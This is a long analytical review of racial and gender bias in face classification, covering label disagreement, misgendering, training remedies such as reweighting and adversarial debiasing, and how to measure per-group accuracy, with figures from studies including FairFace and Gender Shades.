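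High agreement may not be a good sign. Khan and Fu suspect that datasets agree on who is Black because they all contain the same narrow type of Black face. To test this, they collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), and strongly on Gambians (0.89). They agreed much less on Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). With only 27 to 49 faces per group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gaps are large. On a platform with many users in the Philippines, a label called "Asian" or "Southeast Asian" will probably work less well than its overall accuracy suggests.

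Khan and Fu attribute the disagreement to conflicting rules for assigning race rather than to gaps in the data. They split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. These classifiers mostly agreed with each other more than classifiers from different datasets did, despite having a third of the training images. I don't think this settles the question. Thirds of one dataset share the same kinds of photographs and missing groups as well as the same annotators, so classifiers trained on them would tend to make the same mistakes even if all annotators followed the same rules. The gain in agreement was also small, from 0.549 to 0.596 on FairFace faces.

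Khan and Fu also found that disagreement fell on particular people rather than on odd photographs, which they could check because BFW and RFW contain several pictures of each person. This result matters more for moderation because such errors don't average out over a user's uploads. If the software mislabels someone in one picture, it will probably mislabel them in later ones too.

### Perceived race and reported race

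Hanna and colleagues would object to race labels even if they were consistent across datasets. They regard race as a product of history, law and institutions, and criticise researchers for treating it as a fixed attribute of a person, like height. They also distinguish several meanings of "race": the identity a person would name, the box they tick on a form, the race others take them for, the race they believe others take them for, and physical features such as skin colour and hair texture. These can differ for the same person. The race ticked on a form is reasonable for studying disease rates, while the race others see suits research on racial profiling and discrimination in public places.

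The race labels in the FairFace dataset record how other people perceived someone's race from a photo. Kärkkäinen and Joo borrowed the dataset's race categories from the US Census Bureau, which had itself relied on interviewers to identify people's race until the 1960 census, when it moved to asking people themselves.

In *Face the Facts*, Owens, Freiburger and colleagues (2024) prefer self-reported labels for testing classifiers, because any harm they find then falls on actual members of the group. They gathered 1,492 faces of people who had reported their own race and gender, 220 of them multiracial, and ran four gender classifiers on them. All four did worst on Black women, and DeepFace, mentioned earlier as a cross-check on web images, labelled only 20% of the Black women as women. The test set is limited because its pictures come from psychology databases, where people pose with neutral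 expressions.

### Misgendering

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 research papers that developed or tested automatic gender recognition. In about 95% of them, researchers treated gender as having exactly two values, in 72% as unchangeable, and in 60% as visible in the body. The last two figures are lower mostly because many researchers didn't discuss whether gender can change or be seen in the body. FairFace also uses two gender labels.

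In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) measured how commercial services label people who don't fit the services' gender categories. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their own posts, and sent them to four services. The figures below are the share of photographs for which each service returned the right gender.

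| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average error rate for trans men was 29.5%, about twelve times the rate for the #man photographs. For trans women it was about seven times the rate for #woman. The bottom row has zeros because the services could only answer "male" or "female", and neither was correct. Scheuerman and colleagues kept only clear pictures of a single, mostly visible face, so the services may well do worse on ordinary uploads. The hashtags are an imperfect guide to gender, because a trans man may write #man. The products are also old, and Owens and colleagues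 note that Microsoft and IBM no longer offer gender recognition to the public.

Neither this table nor the FairFace dataset can show the FairFace model's error rate, because the dataset's labels record how workers perceived each face. If the workers labeled a trans man as a woman and the model does the same, the test counts the model's answer as correct. Accuracy on these labels measures how well a model reproduces the workers' perceptions, including their misgendering.

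Keyes argues that an error rate which falls mainly on one group is discrimination, even if that group is a small part of the population and every classifier makes some errors. Keyes adds that trans people are already misgendered in bathrooms, in hospitals and on identity documents. The argument seems right for moderation in particular, where the mistake has consequences. One photograph in the Instagram set showed a shirtless trans man with surgical scars on his chest, and Amazon's service classified him as female. Under a nudity rule that depends on whether a breast is female, that label could get the picture removed.

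Adding a third category wouldn't help much, because non-binary people don't share a particular appearance. One genderqueer user's caption told people not to use female terms, but every service still labelled the photo "female". Keyes considers trans-inclusive gender recognition a contradiction, since the technology defines someone's gender without asking them. *Auto-essentialization* (Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna, 2021) goes further and treats the gender binary itself as a tool of colonial power that facial analysis continues. Better accuracy wouldn't answer this objection, because it is an objection to the categories themselves.

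Developers can at least make clear that a gender label describes appearance. Clarifai called its attribute "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine". It also showed both scores, so Scheuerman and colleagues could see that it had rated one young woman 0.500002 likely to be female. If it had returned only the label, they would not have known that the two scores were almost equal.

### Reasons to keep the categories

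Critics of racial categories mostly don't want researchers to stop using them. Hanna and colleagues reject a proposal to replace race with "race-like" groups, which software would derive from patterns such as segregation. They argue that race still has power over people's lives even though society made it up, and that everyone would read the substitute groups as race anyway.

The best defence of perceived labels is that they are the right measurement for studying how people react to a face. Someone who posts a racist caption, or a stranger who reports a picture as indecent, responds to the face they see without knowing how the person pictured identifies on a census form. Audits also need labels of some kind. For example, Leu and colleagues could compare a filter's errors on women and men only because annotators had labelled gender.

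This argument supports labelling a test set much better than it supports labelling every upload. A wrong label in an audit makes an average slightly less accurate but doesn't cause anyone to lose a post, whereas in a live filter it can decide what happens to the photograph of someone who never agreed to be labelled. Even in an audit, labels from Mechanical Turk workers reflect how only one group sees faces. Khan and Fu cite research showing that people's own racial identity affects how they classify others, so viewers in Manila or Lagos may classify the same face differently.

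Perceived labels would be more useful if datasets recorded how workers disagreed. If two workers called a face Latino and one called it White, an auditor could leave it out, or check whether a filter treats such faces worse than those all the workers agreed on. Kärkkäinen and Joo released only the final label for each face, so anyone who wants individual votes would have to pay workers to label the faces again.

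## Why skewed training data gives uneven accuracy, and how training can correct it

To train a classifier on labelled faces, software adjusts the network a little after each small batch of photographs, thousands of times, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which for one face is minus the natural logarithm of the score the model gave the correct label. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30.

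Training aims for the lowest average loss over the whole dataset, and that average breaks down by group:

average loss = (share of group A × loss on group A) + (share of group B × loss on group B) + …

A group with 5% of the images gets 5% of the weight in the total training loss, however badly the model does on it. Suppose a hypothetical dataset has 9,500 faces from group A and 500 from group B, and training could produce either of two models.

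| | Errors on A | Errors on B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 380 (4%) | 150 (30%) | 530 |
| Model 2 | 475 (5%) | 60 (12%) | 535 |

Training would end with model 1, because it makes five fewer mistakes in total than model 2. Model 2 cuts group B's error rate by 18 percentage points and raises group A's by only one, but group A has 19 times as many faces. With 5,000 faces from each group, model 1 would make 1,700 errors and model 2 would make 850. Real training compares losses instead of counting errors, but group size affects the total in the same way.

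This argument is weaker for large networks. ResNet-34, the network behind the FairFace model, has more than 20 million adjustable numbers, and with enough training a network of that size can get nearly every training face right in both groups. Training then no longer has to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other, so the group shares don't matter in that way. The model may still do worse on new faces from group B, because 500 examples weren't enough to learn from.

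### Three kinds of skew

Having too few examples is a separate problem from giving them too little weight. If 2% of the people in group B wear both glasses and a headscarf, 500 faces from that group will include about ten of them, too few for a model to learn how such faces vary with lighting, angle and age. Giving those ten pictures more weight doesn't add any variety.

A skewed mix of labels can cause errors even in a large group. Suppose 60% of the faces in a dataset are women, and some faces have features that appear at the same rate among women and men. A model minimizes its loss on those faces by giving "female" a score of 0.6, so it labels them all female. It outputs "male" only when the features are more than 1.5 times as common in men as in women.

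Kärkkäinen and Joo found that a gender classifier trained on CelebA, a celebrity dataset with more women than men, mislabelled men more often than women. On photographs from outside the dataset, it correctly labelled 94.7% of women but only 82.9% of men. The gap was much larger for East Asian faces, at 93.9% of women and 65.3% of men, probably because CelebA has few of them. An uneven gender ratio affects a classifier most when it has little other evidence, so it reduces accuracy most in groups with few training examples.

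Models also learn features that work for one group and fail for another. Long hair is a good clue that a celebrity is a woman, but a much weaker one in a population where many women wear their hair short. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) looked for signs that IBM's commercial gender classifier used hair length as a shortcut. They assembled 1,204 portraits of politicians from three African and three European countries, closely following the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. The classifier correctly labelled 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair, compared with 99.5% and 90% for light-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women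 (72%) than among the light-skinned women (46%).

Hairstyles explain only part of the gap. If 46% of the dark-skinned women had worn their hair short, and accuracy at each hair length had stayed the same, the service would have classified about 84% of them correctly instead of 80%. It classified about 95% of light-skinned women correctly. These are rough estimates, since the hair figures don't quite match the reported overall accuracies.

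### The same network on four datasets

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested how much the choice of dataset matters by training ResNet-34 on FairFace, UTKFace, LFWA+ and CelebA in turn, with the same settings. They then tested all four models on photographs from other sources:

- 5,000 faces from geotagged tweets in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela
- 8,000 faces from photographs that news outlets had posted
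- 8,000 faces from images of protests and other crowds, mostly found through Google's image search

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled these faces too. The table gives gender accuracy over the 14 combinations of race and gender.

| Training set | Mean | Best-served group | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 94.4% | 99.1% (Middle Eastern men) | 87.3% (East Asian men) |
| CelebA | 86.6% | 95.8% (White women) | 65.3% (East Asian men) |
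| UTKFace | 85.9% | 97.8% (Indian men) | 73.0% (Middle Eastern women) |
| LFWA+ | 76.6% | 98.8% (Middle Eastern men) | 43.2% (Black women) |

All four models did well on their best-served group and differed mostly on their worst-served groups. The model trained on LFWA+ labelled most Black women as men, which is worse than random guessing. A test on White men alone would have missed this, because the model was almost as accurate on them as the FairFace model, at 94.6% against 96.7%.

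FairFace is much larger than UTKFace and LFWA+, so Kärkkäinen and Joo tested whether size explained its advantage by also training on 9,000 and 18,000 of its images. Averaged over the three test sources, gender accuracy was 92.6% with 9,000 images, 94.1% with 18,000 and 95.7% with the full training set. Even the model trained on 9,000 images was more accurate than those trained on UTKFace (90.4%) and on CelebA's 200,000 celebrity photographs (87.0%).

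More training images still improved accuracy, but by much more for some groups than for others. Training on the full set instead of 9,000 images raised race classification accuracy from 88.5% to 92.8% for White faces and from 54.4% to 74.2% for Middle Eastern faces. Gender classification accuracy for children under ten rose from 76.0% to 83.3%.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of racial balance, though. FairFace also differs from the other datasets because it contains mostly ordinary snapshots, and workers from the same website labelled both its images and the test images. A cleaner test would have compared two equally large sets of Flickr faces, one racially balanced and one mostly White, but Kärkkäinen and Joo don't report one.

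Their other results make the shared workers a less likely explanation, at least for gender. The FairFace model beat the other three models on the datasets they were trained on, except on White faces in LFWA+, where it trailed by one percentage point. On CelebA, for example, it reached 98.1% accuracy, while the model trained on CelebA reached 97.1%.

Balanced training did much less for race labels than for gender labels. On the FairFace dataset itself, with the categories reduced to White, Black, Asian and Indian, the FairFace model labelled 93.7% of White faces correctly but only 75.4% of the others. On the outside photographs, with all seven categories, accuracy varied enormously:

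| Perceived race | Race label correct |
|---|---|
| White | 92.8% |
| Black | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% |
| Indian | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% |
| Latino | 24.7% |

More data didn't improve accuracy on Latino faces, which was 28.1% for the version trained on 9,000 images. The category itself is probably the problem, since equal numbers don't make Latino faces easier to tell from White, Indian or Middle Eastern ones. Skewed data still gave worse results on non-White faces overall. The model trained on LFWA+ classified 96.9% of White faces correctly but only 34.8% of the others, largely because it labeled most people White. The FairFace model classified 63.9% of non-White faces correctly.

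### Causes beyond the racial mix

In the published version of their paper, Kärkkäinen and Joo write that model biases are "mainly caused by dataset biases". Several experiments complicate this claim, though some are weaker evidence than their titles suggest.

Muthukumar and colleagues first tested whether skin colour itself causes errors in gender classifiers. They lightened the skin in portraits of dark-skinned women and darkened it in portraits of light-skinned women, without changing anything else in the pictures. One method shifted the skin's brightness by a fixed amount, and a slower, more realistic one matched its whole range of brightness to that of a different skin tone. Lightening corrected the label for only five of 212 dark-skinned women with the first method and nine with the second. Darkening caused a wrong label for none of 296 light-skinned women with the first method and two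 with the second.

They then trained classifiers on pictures cropped so tightly that no hair was visible, but the gap remained. In one version, the classifier was right for 82% of dark-skinned women and 98% of light-skinned women.

To find out what else the network might be using, Muthukumar and colleagues searched for the smallest part of each picture that still produced the same label. For women this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with makeup, and for men the nose and forehead. They suggest that the gap comes from differences in facial structure between women of African and European descent. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by altering facial structure, as they had with skin colour. They also ran the search on their own small network, trained on CelebA, rather than on IBM's service.

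Facial structure isn't really a separate explanation from training data either, since a network that learned what women's cheeks look like from mostly White celebrities would fail on other women because of that data. Muthukumar and colleagues had hoped to build a classifier that ignored skin colour, which would have reduced the need for diverse data, but they ended up calling for training sets that vary by profession, cultural norms and economic status as well as ethnicity. Their finding on skin colour also comes from well-lit official portraits, so it is weak evidence about the dark, blurry uploads a moderation team may see.

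Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied networks that recognise objects or actions in everyday photographs. They discarded pictures until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women. A second network then predicted the gender of the person in each picture without seeing the picture. Given only the balanced object or action labels, it was right about 53% of the time, close to chance. Given the recognition networks' outputs, it was right 63% of the time on COCO, the object dataset, and 75% on imSitu, the action dataset.

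Wang and colleagues define bias amplification as how much more often an attacker correctly guesses gender from a model's predictions than from the labels, after adding random mistakes to the labels so that both are equally accurate. Balancing the training data hardly changed this gap, which went from 9.9 to 10.4 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 21.6 on imSitu.

"Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough" explains that a dataset can't be balanced on features that no one has labelled. If children often appear in cooking pictures, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Because children appear more often with women than with men, the model will then predict cooking too often for women, even if the training set has equal numbers of men and women cooking. The FairFace dataset has the same limitation, since it has no labels for makeup, hair length or setting.

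The measured size of the effect is less convincing, because the attacker received the model's raw scores but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Raw scores carry more information, so the attacker would probably do better with them even if the model had amplified nothing. A model can also reveal gender without being less accurate for one gender.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, ran something closer to the missing experiment. They took all their training images from one dataset and changed only the racial mix. Their task was one-to-one face matching, not classification. Each training set had 5,000 people with 18 pictures each, and they tried 89 mixes of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Two of the results were:

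| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% of each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |

Variance here is the average squared distance of the four accuracies from their mean, so a lower number means more even results. With equal shares of training data, accuracy was nine points higher on Caucasian faces than on the two groups with the lowest accuracy. The skewed mix gave more even results, partly because accuracy on African faces rose 1.3 points and partly because accuracy on Caucasian faces fell 1.4 points.

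The advantage of a 30% African share over 25% may be mostly luck. As Gwilliam and colleagues raised the African share from 23% to 30% in five steps and lowered the Indian share to match, the variance went 10.5, 13.3, 10.4, 12.2 and 8.2. A real effect of the mix would probably change the variance more smoothly. With 89 mixes to compare, some will look good by chance.

Their experiments with training on a single race are stronger evidence, because they averaged five runs of each. A model trained only on Caucasian faces judged 76.4% of Asian pairs correctly, while one trained only on Asian faces judged 71.8% correctly. Accuracy on a group must therefore depend on more than the number of training faces from that group. Gwilliam and colleagues point out that the Asian and Indian training pictures were mostly close-ups, unlike the test pictures, so the same number of images can be less useful for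 one group than for another.

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, kept the data fixed and changed the network. They trained 29 network designs, in 355 runs with different settings, to identify people in gender-balanced portions of the CelebA and VGGFace2 datasets. For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than the right person's picture. They compared the average counts for men and women.

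More accurate networks were not reliably fairer. Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between the error rate and the gender gap was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. The researchers then automatically searched 729 variants of one design, along with training settings, for networks with low error and a small gender gap. On CelebA, the search found three networks with error rates of 3–4% that beat every highly accurate standard design on error and gender gap together.

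Dooley and colleagues go too far in concluding that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". All their runs used data balanced only by gender, and a different dataset might have changed the gaps as much as a different network did. But Krishnan and colleagues also found that the choice of network changed the gaps in gender classification, on UTKFace and FairFace. A developer who is already comparing several networks for accuracy should also compare their gaps between groups, which takes almost no extra work.

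### Reweighting and resampling

Often a developer can't collect more data and has to change the training instead. Dooley and colleagues judge that such remedies have had limited success in face recognition.

The simplest method is to weight each face by the smallest group's share of the data divided by its own group's share. In the example with 9,500 and 500 faces, each group B face gets a weight of 1 and each group A face gets 1/19. The two groups then count equally, and training would end with model 2. Label mistakes in group B also matter more, since one mislabelled face there now counts as much as 19 from group A.

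Resampling has a similar effect. The developer either shows the network group B's faces more often or discards some of group A's. Discarding images can make the model perform worse. When Wang and colleagues cut COCO's training set from 22,826 images to 6,156 to balance it, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

Yang, Gupta and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems*, tested reweighting and several other remedies on face detectors. They paid for labels of perceived gender, age and skin tone on 37,000 faces from the WIDER FACE benchmark, then measured the share of faces in each group that a detector found. The table gives results for the larger of their two main detectors. The last column is the standard deviation, which measures how far the groups typically are from their average.

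| Training method | Faces found, average over groups | Standard deviation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.9% | 1.19 points |
| Reweighting | 70.9% | 1.11 points |
| Gradient reversal | 69.8% | 1.01 points |
| Confusion loss | 71.3% | 1.04 points |
| Attribute-orthogonal | 70.7% | 1.02 points |

Reweighting did no harm here but helped little. On the smaller detector, it narrowed the gaps between skin tones from 1.31 points to 0.98 but widened the gaps between age groups from 1.54 to 1.69. Yang and colleagues note that the method usually works poorly when a group has too few examples.

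### Training for the worst-served group

A more aggressive approach is to minimise the highest loss of any group instead of the average loss. During training, the software tracks each group's loss and keeps raising the weight of the group with the highest. Unlike ordinary reweighting, which depends only on group size, this method also gives extra weight to a large group if the model handles it badly.

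Training for the worst-served group can cause far more errors than it prevents. Suppose the example also included a model 3, which makes errors on 11% of each group. Reweighting would still choose model 2, because its two error rates average 8.5%. Training for the worst-served group would choose model 3, because its worst rate is 11% and model 2's is 12%. Over the 10,000 faces, choosing model 3 instead of model 2 would prevent five errors on group B and cause 570 more on group A.

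Philosophers call it levelling down when things become more equal because the better-off are made worse off, with little or no benefit to anyone else. A small loss of accuracy for a well-served group can be worth accepting if the other group gains a lot. To judge this, developers need to compare each group's accuracy before and after the change, because the gap can shrink by the same amount whether or not the other group gains.

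The method also does little for a network that has memorised its training faces, because the loss is then near zero for every group and no group needs more weight. Developers therefore tend to stop training early, or restrict the network in some other way, so that the loss still differs between groups.

### Removing group information

Adversarial training tries to stop a network from using gender or race at all. A second network, the critic, tries to predict the person's group from the main network's internal values. The main network has to do its own task well while making the critic fail:

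loss for the main network = loss on its task − λ × loss of the critic

λ sets how much the critic's errors count in training. A developer can try to remove information about race from a gender classifier, but not information about gender, which the classifier needs.

Wang and colleagues did this with gender in their object and action recognition models. On COCO, bias amplification fell from 9.9 points to 4.6, while F1 fell only from 53.8 to 52.5. On imSitu, amplification fell from 20.5 points to 6.6, and F1 from 40.1 to 37.9. Covering the people with black boxes cut amplification on COCO to 5.3 points, but F1 dropped to 41.8 because the boxes also hid objects the model was supposed to recognise.

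The gradient reversal row in the table above applies the same idea to face detection. Yang and colleagues report the average detection rate for the two genders and the standard deviation between them, which together give the rate for each. With ordinary training, the detector found roughly 70.2% of faces of the worse-served gender and 72.4% of the other. With gradient reversal, it found about 69.3% and 70.8%. The gap shrank by levelling down, with both rates falling and the higher one falling more.

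This method doesn't always level down. The confusion loss in the table is a variant that trains the network until the critic's scores are spread evenly across the groups. By the same calculation, it slightly raised accuracy for both genders, to about 70.7% and 72.6%.

Yang and colleagues also argue that removing group information can throw away useful features. Glasses, for instance, are related to age but help a detector find a face. Their method, attribute-orthogonal detection, lets the network keep such features but penalises overlap between the numbers used to find faces and those used to predict the group. On the smaller detector, it cut the standard deviation by about 10%, more than any other method they tried, without finding fewer faces.

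### Generated training images

Developers can also fill gaps in a dataset with generated faces or edited copies of real ones, such as the same woman with different skin or hair. Because this adds pictures for one group without removing any from the others, it is less likely to lower accuracy for those other groups. The more even results from SynthFaces, described earlier, came from recognition and other tasks, not gender classification.

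Editing works only if the software changes one feature at a time. Muthukumar and colleagues decided against using generators for their skin colour test because the generators of 2018 were trained on celebrity pictures and couldn't change one feature without altering others. They also doubted that such tools could handle the hairstyles of under-represented groups. Generators have improved a lot since then, but the problem can still arise in a subtler form. If a tool that darkens skin also makes the jaw heavier, its pictures labelled "female" will wrongly teach the classifier that dark-skinned women have heavier jaws.

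Whether new people or new pictures of the same people help more depends on the task. Gwilliam and colleagues added 12,500 real pictures of one race to a recognition dataset, either as five more pictures of each existing person or as 1,250 new people. The extra pictures of existing people improved accuracy more in all but one of their comparisons. But recognition depends on learning what stays the same across pictures of one person, while a gender classifier has to cope with differences between people, so edited copies of the same faces would probably help it less.

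### Text guidance

Krishnan (2025), in *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification*, trains a gender classifier on pictures with captions. The captions are meant to draw the network towards meaningful features, which should carry over better to other groups. The method doesn't need race labels, so it is attractive where they are difficult to collect.

In the more successful of two versions, the network combines features from the image and its caption before predicting a label. An extra module learns to produce caption-like features from the image alone, so the trained classifier can handle photographs without captions. Krishnan trained the network on CelebA, using captions from BLIP, an image-captioning model, and tested it on FairFace, UTKFace and DiveFace, which is balanced across three broad ethnic groups.

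On FairFace, overall accuracy rose from 84.3% for a network trained on pictures alone to 87.7% for one trained with captions. The standard deviation across the 14 combinations of race and gender fell from 7.8 points to 4.2. Accuracy for Black women, the worst-served group, rose from 64.2% to 77.0%, while accuracy for Black men fell from 89.5% to 85.0%. This looks partly like a shift towards answering "female" for Black faces, but average accuracy for Black women and men together still rose by about four points. Accuracy rose for ten of the 14 combinations, fell for three and stayed the same for one, so the method evened out accuracy mostly by raising it.

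Krishnan claims that the new method has the lowest ratio of best to worst accuracy on all three datasets, but the FairFace results contradict this. CLIP, an older method that trains on pictures and captions together, had a ratio of 1.185, against 1.204 for the new method. CLIP's accuracy for its worst-served group, Southeast Asian men, was 79.2%, two points higher than the new method's accuracy for Black women. The new method had higher overall accuracy and a lower standard deviation, but a team that cares most about the worst-served group might reasonably choose CLIP.

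The results also show why a developer should measure fairness on a dataset other than the one used in training. The version with the smallest gap between men and women on CelebA used captions built from the dataset's 40 attribute labels, such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". On FairFace it was only middling, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

Text guidance recovered some, but not all, of the accuracy lost to CelebA's skew. On UTKFace, which none of the models had trained on, Krishnan reports 87.9% accuracy for the network trained on CelebA pictures alone and 92.1% with captions. Kärkkäinen and Joo report 94% for the FairFace model, on both White and non-White faces. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks and probably different test images, but it suggests that captions closed about two-thirds of the gap.

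## Testing a face classifier on each demographic group

A change in training can help one group and harm another, as Krishnan's captions did for Black women and Black men. Developers therefore need to measure a classifier's accuracy on each group separately. A random sample of uploads will contain too few people from most groups to do this, so they have to build a test set for the purpose.

### Building the test set

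The test faces should come from a different source than the training faces, so that quirks the two sets share don't inflate the classifier's measured accuracy. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured this effect using four race categories. The classifier they trained on LFWA+ labelled 86.6% of non-White faces correctly on LFWA+ itself, 54.1% on the FairFace dataset and 38.0% on UTKFace.

The test set should also have the same number of faces in each cell, meaning each combination of groups, such as Black women. How many faces that should be depends on how much uncertainty the developer can accept. If a classifier is right on a share *p* of *n* faces, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is roughly:

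p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a classifier correctly labels 90% of 142 Black women, the 95% confidence interval is 90% ± 4.9 percentage points, so its true accuracy for Black women could easily be 86% or 94%. With 534 women, the interval narrows to ± 2.5 points. Narrowing it to ± 1 point would take about 3,460 faces per group, or about 48,000 for the 14 combinations of seven races and two genders.

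The accuracy gap between two groups is less certain than either group's accuracy. If a classifier is right on 95% of White men and 90% of Black women, with 142 faces in each group, the gap is 5 ± 6.1 points, so there may be no gap. With 534 faces in each group, the gap is 5 ± 3.1 points.

Comparing the best cell with the worst makes this problem bigger. If a classifier's true accuracy were exactly 90% in all 14 cells, a test with 142 faces per cell would still typically show a gap of eight or nine points between the highest and lowest scores by chance, and a test with 534 per cell would show a gap of about four. Testers who find a large gap should therefore check it on new faces from the two extreme cells.

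Faces that the detector misses should count as errors, even though the classifier never sees them, because they aren't a random sample. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* describes replacing any generated picture in which dlib found no face. For one image generator, this meant replacing 20.7% of the pictures of fearful people but only 0.1% of the happy ones, mainly because several generators drew fearful people with their hands over their faces. Replacing them was reasonable in a study of who appears in generated pictures, but in a test of a moderation classifier it would remove some of the hardest cases.

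Vision-language models can also fail by refusing to answer or by giving an answer that isn't one of the labels. Both should count as errors.

### The accuracy disparity

Kärkkäinen and Joo summarise the differences between groups in one number, which they call the maximum accuracy disparity:

ε = log (accuracy on the best-served group / accuracy on the worst-served group)

The disparity is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest group accuracies, so it is zero when every group has the same accuracy. The FairFace paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its published values fit base 10. On photographs from outside sources, the FairFace model correctly labelled the gender of 99.1% of Middle Eastern men and 87.3% of East Asian men. The ratio is 0.991 / 0.873 = 1.135, which gives a disparity of 0.055. For the model trained on LFWA+, the ratio is 0.988 / 0.432 = 2.287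 and the disparity is 0.359.

The base of the logarithm is easy to get wrong because "log" in most programming languages means the natural logarithm. Using it would give the FairFace model a disparity of 0.127, coincidentally the value Kärkkäinen and Joo report for the model trained on UTKFace, whose accuracy is much less even across groups.

The disparity depends on only two groups. For the model trained on CelebA it is 0.166, but it would be 0.096 without East Asian men. It also compares accuracies rather than error rates. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of one group and 99% of another has a disparity of only 0.004, although its error rate is ten times as high for the second group.

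The disparity also doesn't measure how good the classifier is. Labelling faces by tossing a coin would give a disparity of about zero. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed photographs of faces to eight vision-language models and asked questions that can't be answered from a face, such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse. One of the models, Llama-3.2-Vision, failed to answer "cannot tell" 99.0% of the time. It also had the smallest gap between groups, at 0.7 points, because it was wrong about nearly everyone.

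Comparing accuracy only across race and gender groups can't reveal a gap between age groups. When the FairFace model classified gender in photographs from other datasets, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points across race groups and 6.6 across age groups.

Researchers often use another condition, equalised odds, which requires that people with the same true label have the same chance of getting each predicted label, whatever their group. For a gender classifier tested across races, this means that accuracy must be the same for women of every race and the same for men of every race, but may differ between women and men. A classifier that was right on 95% of the women and 90% of the men in every race would satisfy equalised odds but have a disparity of 0.023 over the 14 cells, so zero disparity over those cells is the stricter condition.

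Pooling women and men when calculating the disparity can hide large violations of equalised odds. With the two genders averaged within each race, the model trained on LFWA+ had its highest accuracy on White faces (81.3%) and its lowest on Black faces (70.3%). That is a disparity of 0.063, close to the FairFace model's 0.055 over all 14 combinations of race and gender. But the LFWA+ model was right on 97.4% of Black men and 43.2% of Black women.

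### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) showed that a classifier's average accuracy can hide large differences between demographic groups. They tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service, on their Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' portraits balanced by gender and skin type. They compared the results for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

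Older benchmarks were poorly suited to this comparison because most of the people in them were lighter-skinned, 79.6% in IJB-A and 86.2% in Adience. On Adience, a classifier that was right on 99% of lighter-skinned people but only 70% of darker-skinned people would score 95% overall.

*Gender Shades* reports the highest error rates, up to 34.7%, for darker-skinned women. No service misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The service with the 34.7% error rate was therefore wrong at least 43 times as often on darker-skinned women as on lighter-skinned men, and its accuracy disparity was at least 0.18. With about 1,000 portraits split among four groups, the 34.7% has a margin of error of roughly six points, far too small to explain the gap.

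Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test to find out whether naming the three companies had made a difference. All three had released new versions within seven months. On the same benchmark, the new versions' error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. Amazon's error rate was 31.37% for darker-skinned women but 8.66% overall, and Kairos's was 22.50% for darker-skinned women but 6.60% overall.

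This is good evidence that the named companies improved, and decent evidence that publicity was the reason. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because neither had earlier scores, so we can't tell how fast they were improving without the publicity. The named companies also knew which benchmark they had done badly on, so they could have improved more on its portraits of politicians than on ordinary photographs.

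### Four commercial services in August 2019

Kärkkäinen and Joo's test, in which Microsoft's detector missed about 19% of faces, helps to check this because it used different pictures. They sent 7,476 faces, 534 for each combination of race and gender, to Amazon, Face++, IBM and Microsoft. The disparities below are calculated from the accuracies they published.

| Service | Mean accuracy, misses counted as errors | Worst-served group | Disparity | Mean accuracy, found faces only | Disparity, found faces only |
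|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 94.1% | Black women (90.1%) | 0.040 | 94.1% | 0.040 |
| Microsoft | 80.6% | Black men (71.7%) | 0.080 | 97.5% | 0.018 |
| Face++ | 89.6% | Indian women (77.0%) | 0.105 | 90.1% | 0.104 |
| IBM | 90.0% | Black women (75.8%) | 0.108 | 91.0% | 0.110 |

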